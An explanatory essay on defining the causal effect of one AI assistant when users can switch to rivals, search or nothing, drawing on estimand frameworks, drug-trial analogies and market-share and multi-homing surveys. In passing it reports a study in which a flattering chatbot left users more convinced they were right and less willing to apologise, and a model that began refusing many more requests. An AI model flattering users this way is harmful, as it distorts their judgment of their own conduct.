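# Defining One AI Model's Causal Effect When Users Switch Among Many Assistants

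## What it means for one assistant to have an effect

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that lets people use a trained system called a model. One assistant may run several models, and one model may be used in several assistants. Researchers, regulators and developers want to know whether these products change their users, for example whether a student who writes essays with one for half a year becomes a worse writer, or whether someone who confides in one becomes lonelier.

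Most users of an assistant could have got roughly the same kind of help from a competing assistant or a search engine, and many would not have worked alone even if the assistant had never existed. The claim "assistant A made its users worse at writing" is therefore incomplete without specifying what those users would have done without assistant A.

### Potential outcomes and the counterfactual

Statisticians make such claims exact by starting with one person and one decision. In *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, Imbens and Rubin use the example of taking an aspirin for a headache. How your head would feel an hour later if you took the aspirin is one potential outcome, and how it would feel if you didn't is the other. The aspirin's effect on you is the comparison between the two, and your head may feel the same either way. Statisticians usually write Y(d)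 for the outcome a person would have under option d, whether or not the person chose d.

Only one of the results ever happens. Someone who takes the aspirin never sees what would have happened to them in that hour without it, which is called the counterfactual. A before-and-after comparison doesn't show the counterfactual either. If a student's writing gets worse over six months with an assistant, it might have got just as much worse without one.

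Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistical solution is to ask about the average effect in a group instead of the effect on each individual. That effect is the average result if everyone took the aspirin, minus the average if nobody did. Researchers can then use different people to estimate the two averages.

An average effect can hide effects on individuals. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes an imaginary family of 20 Greek gods in which a heart transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. An average effect of zero for an assistant could likewise hide that it helped some users and harmed others.

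Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. This is easy to overlook with aspirin, because "not taking it" seems to be the obvious alternative. The need to specify an alternative is clearer in another of Imbens and Rubin's examples, a woman who got a good job because she went to college. If she hadn't gone, she might have joined the military or an artists' colony. They call the alternative murky, which makes the effect equally murky. *Causal Inference* is stricter, holding that when more than two actions are possible, "the causal effect of aspirin" has no meaning until someone specifies the contrast, for instance 150 mg a day by mouth for five years against none.

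Not using an assistant is more like not going to college than like not taking aspirin, because it can mean several different things. Someone who doesn't use assistant A might use a rival, search the web, ask a colleague or give up on the task. "Using assistant A" can be vague as well. *Causal Inference* points out that a transplant by a skilled surgeon and one by a poor surgeon are different treatments. The same problem arises when an assistant gives one model to free users and a stronger one to subscribers.

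### A drug that beats a placebo and loses to its rivals

The sign of a drug's effect can depend on what the drug is compared with. For several decades, doctors routinely prescribed beta-blockers to lower blood pressure. Cochrane's *Beta-blockers for hypertension*, a review of 13 randomized trials, found that patients on these drugs had about 20% fewer strokes than patients on a placebo. But they had 24% more strokes than patients on calcium-channel blockers and 30% more than patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors, both newer kinds of drug.

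Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients would have a stroke if untreated. By Cochrane's ratios, about 40 would have one on a beta-blocker and about 32 on a calcium-channel blocker. The beta-blocker therefore prevents about 10 strokes per 1,000 patients compared with no treatment, but adds about 8 compared with the calcium-channel blocker.

This arithmetic assumes that the ratios all apply to one population, but they come from separate trials with different patients, run between the 1970s and the 2000s. Cochrane rated the stroke result against placebo as low-certainty and the results against the newer drugs as moderate-certainty. Still, the confidence intervals for the ratio of stroke risks fall on opposite sides of 1, the value that means no effect. The interval was 0.66 to 0.96 against placebo and 1.11 to 1.40 against calcium-channel blockers.

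Wiysonge, Volmink and Opie (2007) report in *Beta-blockers and the treatment of hypertension* that the trials showing a benefit over placebo or no treatment had been published by 1992, while the evidence that newer drugs did better accumulated between 2002 and 2005. The alternatives had changed while the older beta-blockers stayed the same. Wiysonge and colleagues concluded that doctors should stop starting patients on beta-blockers and that researchers should stop using the older ones as the comparison drug in trials. They did not explain the second recommendation, but showing that a new drug beats a weak one is little evidence that the new drug is good.

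Drug regulators have turned this into a routine. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance that the US regulator adopted from an international body, asks researchers to settle in advance what they are trying to measure. The term for this is the estimand: the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, separate it from the estimator, which is the statistical method, and from the estimate, which is the number that comes out. They list five things that an estimand has to fix:

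- the population
- the treatments under comparison
- the outcome for each person
- the way of summarizing outcomes across people
- the handling of events after the start, such as a patient switching drugs

All five carry over to assistants. A usable estimand might be the difference in average writing-test scores six months from now if all adults who currently use assistant A kept using it, compared with if they all moved to one named alternative. It would also include a rule for people who switch between the two. Studies of digital products tend to describe the product in detail and the comparison group hardly at all. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, which deals with internet-based treatments, recommends describing every arm of the trial completely, including non-digital parts such as whether participants may take antidepressants. A study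 of an assistant would similarly need to specify which apps people in the comparison group may use on their phones.

### Tappin's argument about chatbots

In his mid-2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin applied this reasoning to public claims about AI. He argued that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what would have happened without it, which can determine whether the effect is good or bad. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users may look harmful compared with the judgment of anonymous strangers on Reddit, but harmless or even helpful compared with a sympathetic spouse or an evening of brooding alone. Tappin drew the same lesson from experiments on loneliness, public knowledge and political persuasion.

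He held that different comparisons serve different goals, so the correct one depends on the goal. For someone who wants to know what chatbots do to individuals and to society, the correct comparison is whatever people would otherwise have been doing. This is also why researchers often test a new drug against the existing standard of care.

Tappin called the point a basic feature of causal effects that researchers will recognise, but wrote about it because it still gets lost in the interpretation of studies, in headlines and in policy. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative AI techniques that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that settles what "otherwise" means. It could mean no AI, another version of the same system, or whatever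 other information the person might have come across. The ambiguity matters because companies in breach face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Imbens and Rubin note that courts already use a similar test when they award damages, taking the position the claimant would have been in without the harmful act and subtracting their actual position. In those cases, it is usually clear which act to leave out of the comparison.

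Tappin's rule seems right for the goal he gives it, but applying it requires knowing what chatbot use replaces, for whom and to what extent, and Tappin conceded that this evidence is hard to collect. The answer may also change as adoption spreads, since the friend you would once have called may now be busy with a chatbot. *Causal Inference* calls the general problem interference. When one person's outcome depends on what other people do, the effect on that person is not well defined until someone specifies what the others are doing.

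Tappin wrote mostly about chatbots as a class. If all chatbots disappeared, their users would turn to search engines, to other people or to nothing, but if only assistant A disappeared, many of its users would switch to assistant B. Applying the same rule, which compares what people do with what they would otherwise have done, therefore means using a different comparison for a single assistant, and possibly getting a very different estimate of its effect.

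### An invented example

The figures below are invented and are not a guess about any real assistant. In this example, a large group of adults could all do their written work for the next six months with assistant A, with a rival assistant B, with a search engine, or with no digital help. The whole group would then take a skill test without any aid. Each score is the average that the same group would get under one of these options, so nobody could observe all four.

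| Option for six months | Average score on the unaided test | A's score minus this score |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | |
| Rival assistant B | 61 | −1 |
| Search engine | 68 | −8 |
| No digital help | 70 | −10 |

"The effect of A" is minus 1, minus 8 or minus 10, depending on the comparison. A's developer can truthfully say that users do one point worse with A than with its rival, and a teacher can say that they do ten points worse with A than working alone. Neither has made a statistical mistake, and better data would not resolve the difference, because they are answering different questions.

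The effects in the table differ only in size, but a small change in B's score would make them differ in sign too. If B's score were 58, A would raise scores by 2 compared with B but still lower them by 10 compared with no digital help. These four options are not the only possible comparisons. Researchers running a real study would have to specify details such as whether the search engine may show AI summaries above its results.

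### Choosing a comparison and estimating it

To measure assistant A's effect, researchers must choose a comparison and, separately, estimate the resulting difference without bias. Most of the technical effort in research goes into estimation. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods article, argues that researchers should define the quantity with similar care and state it without reference to any statistical model.

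Bias arises when people choose their tools for reasons that are also related to their scores. Suppose a researcher tests people who already use A and people who use no digital help, and finds that the users score 15 points lower. If 5 of those points are because the people who took up A were already weaker writers, the effect of A is minus 10, and the comparison overstates it by half. Assigning tools at random removes this bias because the groups are then alike on average at the start, so a gap at the end larger than chance would produce comes from the tools.

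Even a perfect trial of A against B could not estimate the minus 10, because nobody in it would go without digital help. Suppose thousands of people are randomly assigned to A or B, use only that assistant for six months, and all sit the test. The researchers find an effect of minus 1, with a narrow margin of error. That estimate is unbiased, and recruiting more people would narrow the margin without moving the result towards minus 10. A newspaper that then reported "assistant A has almost no effect on skill" would be wrong, but an audit of the trial's methods would not reveal the error.

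The usual checks on a study do not catch this either. In the FDA's scheme, researchers run sensitivity analyses to see whether a result holds up under different assumptions, but these analyses target the same estimand as the main analysis, so they do not test whether it is the right estimand.

Randomization is still very valuable, and a survey with the right comparison can be badly wrong. Which one comes closer to the truth depends on how biased the survey is likely to be and how much the trial's comparison differs from the right one. In the invented example, the teacher wants to know how A affects people who would otherwise work alone, and the true figure is minus 10. The biased survey gives minus 15 and the perfect trial of A against B gives minus 1, so the survey is closer.

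## The possible comparisons and the question each answers

The invented example compared assistant A with a rival, with a search engine and with no digital help. Researchers can also compare A with its own previous version, with a world without AI assistants, or with whatever each user would have turned to instead. Each of these six comparisons answers a question that somebody has reason to ask.

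In the formulas below, E[…] means the average over the people who now use A, and Y(d) is still the outcome a person would have under option d. N is a person's next-best alternative, the option they would choose if A were unavailable. It might be assistant B for one person, a search engine for another and nothing for someone else.

| Comparison | Formula | Question | Who might ask it |
|---|---|---|---|
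| Non-use, with search allowed | E[Y(A) − Y(search)] | How do people do with A, compared with looking things up without AI? | An employer considering its first AI tool |
| No digital help | E[Y(A) − Y(none)] | How do people do with A, compared with working unaided? | A teacher who could move essays into the classroom |
| A named rival (competitor-relative effect) | E[Y(A) − Y(B)] | Which of two assistants is better for its users? | A user choosing a product |
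| Each user's next-best alternative (next-best effect) | E[Y(A) − Y(N)] | What difference does it make that A is available? | A developer thinking of withdrawing A, or a regulator thinking of restricting it |
| The previous version, A₀ | E[Y(A) − Y(A₀)] | Did the update help or harm users? | A developer changing how its model behaves |
| No AI assistants anywhere (joint effect) | E[Y(AI world) − Y(no-AI world)], over everyone | What have all the assistants done together? | A society judging the technology |

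The joint effect compares two states of the world instead of two options for one person. It averages over everyone, including people who have never used an assistant. If all assistants vanished, teachers might set different homework and colleagues might have less time to help, so outcomes could change even for non-users.

A comparison without AI can either allow search engines or exclude them, and the two versions are easy to confuse. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an essay-writing experiment that recorded brain activity, separated them by having one group write with a language model, one with a search engine and one with neither. It claimed that the group without tools had the strongest neural connectivity. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), a critique, objects that this oversimplifies the results, because the language-model group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some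 frequency bands. The critique also says the original discusses some group differences without a statistical test, so the brain findings are weak evidence. But the design can show assistant users scoring below one comparison group and above the other on the same measure.

"Without AI" also leaves unclear which older software the control group can use. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how access to AI changes human performance. Some of these trials limited the control group to basic web search or non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee mentioned studies of Copilot, an AI coding tool, and pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before it arrived. The interviewees advised naming the technology that AI displaces and choosing a control group that fits the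 decision at hand.

### Matching the comparison to the decision

Someone choosing between A and B needs the competitor-relative effect, preferably for people like them doing similar tasks. To decide whether to use either one at all, they need a comparison with non-use, and the right one depends on whether they would realistically search the web or work unaided.

A developer considering withdrawing A needs the next-best effect. Each of A's users has the outcome Y(A) while A is on the market and would have Y(N) after the withdrawal. The average change for these users is therefore E[Y(N) − Y(A)], which is the next-best effect with its sign reversed. If A's next-best effect on a skill test is minus 4 points, withdrawing it would raise its users' average score by 4 points. If they make up a tenth of the population, the population average would rise by 0.4 points, provided the withdrawal doesn't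 affect anyone else.

Economists faced the same problem when evaluating public services. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2016) re-examines a trial of Head Start, the US government's preschool programme for disadvantaged children. The trial offered places by lottery from 2002, but about a third of the control group went to other preschools. The paper separates the effect of offering a place, the effect of attending compared with the child's next-best alternative, and the effect of attending compared with no preschool. In the first year, an offer raised test scores by 0.17 standard deviations on average. That average includes children whose attendance the offer didn't change, because they would have gone to Head Start anyway or turned the place down. For the children who attended because of the offer, the gain over their next-best alternative was 0.25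 standard deviations.

A government deciding whether to offer more places needs the next-best effect, because the new children will come from those same alternatives. In Kline and Walters's model, the effect of extra offers on average scores is the next-best effect multiplied by the share of children whose preschool changes. This result assumes that other preschools have room. If their places are limited, each child who leaves for Head Start frees a place for another child, and the government needs to count that child's gain too.

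Rival assistants can usually take on more users, so this complication seems less serious for them than for preschools. The next-best effect is then the right quantity for most decisions about whether one assistant should stay available. But a regulator has to work out which alternatives its order would leave. An order against A alone leaves B in place, but an order against every assistant with some feature, such as memory of intimate conversations, also removes B if B has that feature. The formula is the same in both cases, but N differs for many users, and so does the effect.

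N also changes when a developer withdraws a model but keeps the assistant. Most users would probably stay and use the replacement model. So the next-best alternative to a model may be another model from the same company, even if the next-best alternative to the whole assistant is a rival assistant.

The effect of A ever having existed is harder to determine. The next-best effect measured today holds today's rivals fixed, but without A, B might have been a different product or might not have existed. B's developer may have copied features from A, or built B only because A sold well.

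### Where the next-best effect misleads

The next-best effect is the wrong quantity for a developer choosing between two designs. In the invented example, average scores on an unaided writing test were 60 after six months with A and 61 with B. If all of A's users would move to B if they lost A, the next-best effect is minus 1. Suppose that a modified copy of A, which asks users to write a first draft before it helps, would give an average of 66. The redesign would then raise scores by 6 points, but a developer who looked only at the next-best effect might conclude that there is little to fix.

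The next-best alternative drops out of the calculation when the same people use both designs. Calling the modified copy A*, the difference between the two next-best effects is

[Y(A\*) − Y(N)] − [Y(A) − Y(N)] = Y(A\*) − Y(A).

If the redesign drives some users away, what they would do without A matters again. If a fifth of A's users dislike writing first drafts and leave for B, their scores rise by 1 point instead of 6, and the average gain falls from 6 to 5. If they left for a rival that was much worse for skills than A, their losses could cancel the whole gain. A developer deciding whether to release the redesign should compare the designs among the users who would stay, and compare A with the next-best alternative among those who would leave.

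Experiments often compare chatbot designs, and readers can mistake the result for the effect of using a chatbot at all. Tappin discusses a study in *Science* in which participants talked through a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who used the flattering one were more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to apologise. The study measured the effect of more flattery against less, which a developer adjusting its model's tone needs to know, but it did not compare using a chatbot with not using one.

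Even a developer should compare its model with a design it might release. In one of the experiments, the researchers instructed the non-flattering chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few companies would sell that product, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of a realistic change of tone.

The previous version of a model is a convenient comparison, but developers often change many things in one update. If users do worse after the update, the comparison shows that it harmed them but not which change was responsible. Comparing the model with a copy that differs in only one respect can show the effect of that difference. Either way, the version used for comparison must stay the same throughout the study. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was planning a cybersecurity trial when a publicly available model began refusing many more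 requests under the same name. The team could no longer get the earlier version.

### Non-use when search engines contain AI

A control group told to use Google as usual would get AI help with some questions but not others, even if its members never opened an assistant. Google shows AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a model, above its ordinary results for some searches. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people choose to visit a chatbot, whereas AI search appears automatically in searches they were already making. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of users' browsing and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an overview.

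Researchers can define the search option in several ways:

- **Search with the AI removed.** Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks. They blocked AI overviews and all other known tools based on language models for the control group, on both the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in that group reported occasional use of AI.
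- **Search as it was at an earlier date.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, cites a control condition from Anthropic that allowed "2023 level online resources".
- **Search as it is now**, with the summaries included.

None of these comparisons perfectly isolates a model's effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people use AI to generate online content, so a search engine without AI summaries can still return pages written by AI.

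The choice affects the size of the estimate. Write "search" for search without AI and "search+" for search with summaries. Then

E[Y(A) − Y(search)] = E[Y(A) − Y(search+)] + E[Y(search+) − Y(search)].

The effect of A compared with AI-free search is its effect compared with today's search, plus the effect of the summaries. In the invented example, the average score with a search engine was 68. If that score was for AI-free search and the score with summaries is 65, the effect of A is minus 8 compared with AI-free search and minus 5 compared with today's search. The 3-point difference is the effect of the search company's AI. Withdrawing A would not recover those 3 points for users who moved to search, because they would still see the summaries.

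For decisions about A alone, the search option should therefore be search as it is now, since some of A's users would switch to it. Estimating the joint effect requires comparison with a world in which search has no AI either. A copy of the web from 2023 only approximates that world, because the web would have kept changing without AI.

Hong and colleagues wanted to know what language models in general do for beginners, so blocking the summaries made sense. Participants with AI access could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, switch between them, or use several at once, and they received two new releases during the eight-week trial. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to three companies' models compared with AI-free search, and it could not have isolated the effect of any one model.

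### When the alternative depends on other people

Other people often determine a user's next-best alternative. Suppose an employee's company allows only assistant A. If A stopped working for a day, she might search the web, ask a colleague, or break the rule and open B on her own phone. If the developer withdrew A for good, her company would probably buy B within a few months, and N would become B. A study of a one-day outage would therefore compare A mostly with search and colleagues, and could be a poor guide to the effect of a permanent withdrawal. An estimand has to specify how long A is gone, who chooses the replacement, and whether use against the rules counts. The company's own comparison is simpler because it chooses for all its staff, so it can compare A with the product it would buy instead.

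The next-best alternative may also be asking a friend, who may use AI herself. If she asks B and passes on the answer, "asking a friend" is partly a way of using B. If she relies on A, her advice depends on whether she has lost access too. Friends keep A in a trial that blocks it for a few hundred participants, lose it in a market-wide withdrawal, and must have no assistant for the joint effect. Y(friend) can differ across these cases.

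The friend's time is limited as well. If a few people lose A, each may get a long conversation with a friend. If millions lose it on the same day, friends will have to divide their attention, much as preschools with a fixed number of places cannot admit everyone who applies. An estimate from a small trial could therefore be accurate for its participants but wrong about a general withdrawal.

Other users would not have asked anyone. Someone may ask a chatbot about a mild headache on a whim, though he would never have searched for it or called a doctor. His next-best alternative is nothing, which is a valid value for N. If researchers replaced it with a search engine, they would be answering a question about somebody else. They do need an outcome that is defined whether or not he asks. The accuracy of the answer is undefined if he never asks, but researchers could instead measure the accuracy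 of his beliefs about headaches a week later.

Some evidence suggests that such questions are common, but it is hard to interpret. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examined what happened after February 5, 2025, when web search inside ChatGPT became available to all its users. It compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had been using Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, with no detectable fall in conventional search. This result would be expected if people would never have typed many of the extra questions into a search engine, but also if ChatGPT had displaced something other than search. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out either a rise or a fall in searching.

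*The New Shape of Search* (2026) followed people across assistants and search engines and found that the two coexist, with search appearing in just under half of sessions. It does not conclude from this that AI leaves the demand for search intact, because records of what people used cannot show what they would have used without AI.

### A complete estimand for skill loss

The question "does assistant A make students worse writers?" needs several more decisions before anyone can study it. Imagine a regulator that is considering an order to take A off the market and wants to know what this would do to students' own writing. A complete estimand for that decision could be:

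| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | First-year university students in one country who used A for at least half of last term's written coursework |
| Outcome | Score on a supervised essay, written without digital help and marked by examiners who do not know which tools the student used |
| Duration | Nine months, with the essay in the final week |
| Option under study | A stays on the market, in whatever version its developer provides |
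| Alternative | Nobody can use A, and each student turns to their own next-best alternative, which may be another assistant or a search engine with AI summaries |
| Permitted switching | In both cases, students may change or combine the available tools whenever they like |
| Summary | Average score if A stays, minus average score if it goes |

Students have to write the essay unaided because the question is about their own skill. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns, AI can improve measured performance without the person improving. An assistant could also hide a loss of skill, since the essays students write with its help may get better while their unaided writing gets worse.

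Researchers are most likely to leave out the rule on switching. The FDA guidance on estimands describes several ways to handle a patient who takes an additional or alternative treatment during a trial, and two of them suit assistants well. Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers use the patient's outcome whatever else the patient took. The regulator's estimand does this because students would be free to switch. Under a hypothetical strategy, researchers ask what the outcome would have been if the patient had not switched. A psychologist might prefer this strategy and ask how students would write after nine months with A as their only assistant, compared with nine months of AI-free search.

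A hypothetical strategy needs careful wording. The FDA's example of a confusing phrase is "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Similarly, a student might go without B because someone has blocked it or because A is good enough, and these could affect learning differently.

Switching can also make two groups look alike. The FDA raises this concern about trials meant to show that one drug is no worse than another, because patients in both groups may end up taking the same additional medicine. Suppose half the students in both of the regulator's scenarios do most of their work with B. Scores in the two scenarios will tend to converge. The small difference is the correct answer for the regulator, since the order would send many students to B, but the psychologist could not take it as proof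 that A has little effect on writing skill.

A trial of this estimand would have to approximate the regulator's order, which would take A from everyone. If the trial blocked A only for randomly chosen students, their classmates could still use it and share its answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people influence one another. Here that might mean blocking A for whole universities, which would come closer to the order but would require many universities to give a precise result.

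*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a one-sentence template for reporting results, with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual, the study period, and the limits on generalizing. The template has no separate slot for switching, so researchers have to write it into the descriptions of the access and the counterfactual. With invented numbers, the finding for the regulator might read: "Among first-year students who rely on A for coursework, keeping A available lowered scores on an unaided essay by 2 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 3) over nine months, compared with removing it for everyone and leaving students free to use any other tool."

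## What people would use if one assistant were unavailable

To estimate assistant A's next-best effect, researchers need to know how many of its users would turn to each alternative. A's diversion share to an alternative is the fraction of its users who would end up there if A disappeared:

diversion share to k = (A's users who would choose k without A) ÷ (all of A's users).

The shares add up to 100% as long as "nothing" counts as an alternative. They set the weight that each comparison gets in the next-best effect.

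Researchers can also calculate diversion shares by amount of use instead of number of users, which can give very different results. Suppose an assistant has 100 users who send it 1,000 messages a week. Ninety of them send 2 messages each and would go back to a search engine if it were unavailable. The other ten send 82 each and would move to assistant B. The diversion share to B is then 10% of users but 82% of messages. Someone counting the people who lose a skill needs the share of users, and someone counting conversations that could go wrong needs the share of messages.

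Actual use also varies from person to person. In a March 2026 survey of US adults, Ipsos (2026) found that 34% of those who had used an AI service in the past week had used one on only one day, and 16% on six or seven days.

### The economists' diversion ratio

Regulators who review mergers want to know how closely two products compete. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines it as the fraction who switch to a given rival among customers who leave a product when its price rises.

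A price rise and a removal can give different diversion ratios for the same pair of products, because different people leave. Suppose A's developer raises the monthly subscription by two dollars. Those who cancel will mostly be price-sensitive users, and many of them may move to a free rival or stop using AI. If the developer withdraws A, the users who would have paid the extra two dollars also have to leave, and they may prefer an expensive rival.

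Conlon and Mortimer show that, in the usual economic models, each person's ranking of the alternatives stays the same whether a product gets more expensive, gets worse or disappears. The change only determines whose rankings count and how much weight each gets, but this can greatly affect estimates of what people would switch to. In a well-known set of data on car sales, the estimated share of switchers who would buy nothing was around 30% lower when they modelled removing a car than when they modelled a small price rise.

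A next-best effect uses the removal version of the diversion share, because that version averages over everyone who uses A. The theory assumes that each customer chooses exactly one product, which is harder to apply to assistants than to cars because a person can use ChatGPT and Gemini on the same afternoon.

### Why market share is a poor stand-in

Market shares are much easier to find than diversion shares, so it is tempting to assume that A's users would spread themselves across the rivals in proportion to the rivals' size. If s is a product's market share, this shortcut sets the diversion share from A to k at

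s(k) ÷ (1 − s(A)).

Comscore, which measures online audiences, found that ChatGPT received 50% of prompts in June 2026, Gemini 30% and Claude 11%, according to Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026). The shortcut predicts from these shares that if ChatGPT vanished, 60% of its prompts would go to Gemini, 22% to Claude and 18% to other assistants. In January the shares were 70%, 17% and 2%, so the prediction would have been about 57% to Gemini, 7% to Claude and 37% to others.

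Under both predictions, every prompt would go to another assistant. Comscore's figures are shares of the prompts that people send to assistants, so they leave out searches, questions to colleagues and questions that people never ask.

As Conlon and Mortimer explain, the shortcut formula correctly gives k's share among people who chose something other than A. Using it to predict what A's users would do without A also assumes that they would choose as those people did. Conlon and Mortimer note a perception that antitrust agencies rely on this assumption when they lack better data.

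It looks doubtful that people who lost access to one assistant would switch to the others in proportion to market share. About 87% of Gemini's mobile users were on Android in December 2025, according to *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026). Google builds Gemini into Android and its office software, and one marketing executive told Digiday that Gemini was gaining users who had never looked for a chatbot, while Claude was growing among knowledge workers. A programmer who uses ChatGPT on a Mac may therefore be much more likely to switch to Claude than its market share suggests, and someone who uses ChatGPT on a cheap Android phone much less likely.

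### Leaving, multi-homing and first-time adoption

Gemini's share of prompts could have risen from 17% to 30% because people left ChatGPT for Gemini, started using Gemini alongside ChatGPT (multi-homing), or used Gemini as their first assistant. Only the people who left show which assistant they prefer to ChatGPT, and market totals don't separate them from the other two groups.

A falling share does not show that anyone left. If the total number of prompts rose by 40% between January and June, ChatGPT's drop from 70% to 50% of prompts would mean that its number of prompts stayed the same. Comscore attributes the shift to use spreading across more assistants as the total grows, and it found that ChatGPT's audience rose from 59 million to 99 million in a year. Cohen and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern between May 2023 and December 2025, when ChatGPT's share of daily mobile users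 fell from 89% to about 79% while the number of those users rose from 122 million to 392 million.

The available figures also measure different things. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts unique users across apps and the web. Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) uses app data from the data vendor Apptopia. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the percentage of US adults who ever use each chatbot, while Ipsos asked about use in the past week.

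| Source | Date | Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | December 2025 | Share of daily mobile users of seven assistants, worldwide | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Blacker | January 2026 | Share of the chatbot app market | 45.3% | 25.2% | – |
| Comscore, in Digiday | January 2026 | Share of prompts, opt-in panel | 70% | 17% | 2% |
| Comscore, in Digiday | June 2026 | Share of prompts, opt-in panel | 50% | 30% | 11% |
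| Sensor Tower | March 2026 | Share of unique users, app and web | under 50% | – | – |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | US adults who ever use it | 44% | 24% | 6% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | US adults who used it in the past week | 31% | 21% | 3% |

The two estimates from phone apps, one month apart, put ChatGPT's share at 78.5% and 45.3%. The market cannot have changed that much in a month. Apptopia's monthly figures apparently cover the United States, and the two companies may also count different apps. A regulator who applied the proportional shortcut to each estimate would get very different predictions.

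The last two rows are percentages of adults, and they can add up to more than the percentage who use any assistant because one person can use several. These percentages also change quickly and vary between surveys. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% of US adults surveyed in May had used an AI platform in the past week, compared with about half in Ipsos's March survey. PPC Land (2026) reported from the same tracker that weekly use had risen since February from 25% to 38% for Gemini and from 4% to 9% for Claude. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that runs its surveys with Ipsos, found a smaller rise for Claude, from 3.0% to 4.3% over three waves in March and April.

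Epoch AI began a monthly version of its survey on October 9–11, 2026, with 2,015 US adults. Its questions now cover the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that changes in wording may affect how people report their use. Small differences between the March and October waves could therefore come from the new wording. Later monthly waves will use the same core questions, so they will be a better guide to trends.

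Even a carefully worded survey question leaves some doubt about who counts as a user. Ipsos asked 264 people who had used Gemini how they had reached it. 47% said they had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results, and 39% said they had used Gemini's website or app. Someone who has only read a summary while searching may not have tried Gemini as a substitute for ChatGPT.

### How many people use more than one assistant

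Estimates of the share of users who multi-home range from under 10% to over 80%. The highest comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey from late 2025. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used two or more assistants in the past six months and 52.9% three or more. But Awan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and technology forums, mainly Reddit communities about AI, machine learning and productivity tools. They acknowledge that the sample, in which about 80% used AI chat daily, probably has too many heavy users and technology professionals.

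Six months is also long enough that someone who used ChatGPT until the autumn and then left it for Claude would count as a user of two assistants, although they never used both in the same week. The 82.4% therefore includes people who switched assistants as well as people who used more than one at a time.

Stricter definitions of use give much lower figures. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counted an American as using an app only if they opened it at least five times in a month. By that standard, 86% of chatbot app users used one app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. When Apptopia included apps opened even once, about 20% used at least two. In *State of Consumer AI 2025*, Moore and Moore (2025) report that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users even visited another big provider. They work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz,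 which invests in AI companies.

Even within a single sample, the number of chatbots people use can depend on how "use" is defined. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), a survey by an AI developer, found that respondents used or had regularly used 4.2 chatbots on average, but the median number they used daily was one.

Ipsos's March survey of a representative sample of US adults offers a rough check. Its percentages for individual services add up to 85%, while about 50% of adults had used any service, which works out to 1.7 services per user. If everyone who used more than one service used exactly two, they would make up 70% of users, but if they averaged three, they would make up 35%. Both figures probably overstate how many people use several assistants, because a ChatGPT user who noticed a summary on Google could count as using two services. According to its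 documentation for the March wave, Epoch AI publishes the individual answers, so anyone can count the overlap directly.

Regular use of a rival is a better guide to what people would do without A than having tried one once. Apptopia's 14% seems a reasonable starting point for phones in the United States, but it leaves out websites and work computers, and a person might use one assistant on a phone and another in the office.

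*One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether someone who already uses B regularly would move there if A disappeared depends on why they use both. Its ten participants, aged 23 to 29, kept a diary of their AI use for four days and were then interviewed. All ten had a main model and turned to others for particular purposes. Some divided a task into stages, with one participant planning an essay in ChatGPT and polishing it in Claude. Others took an answer from one model to another to check it, or used a fast, cheap model for trivial questions and a stronger one for work.

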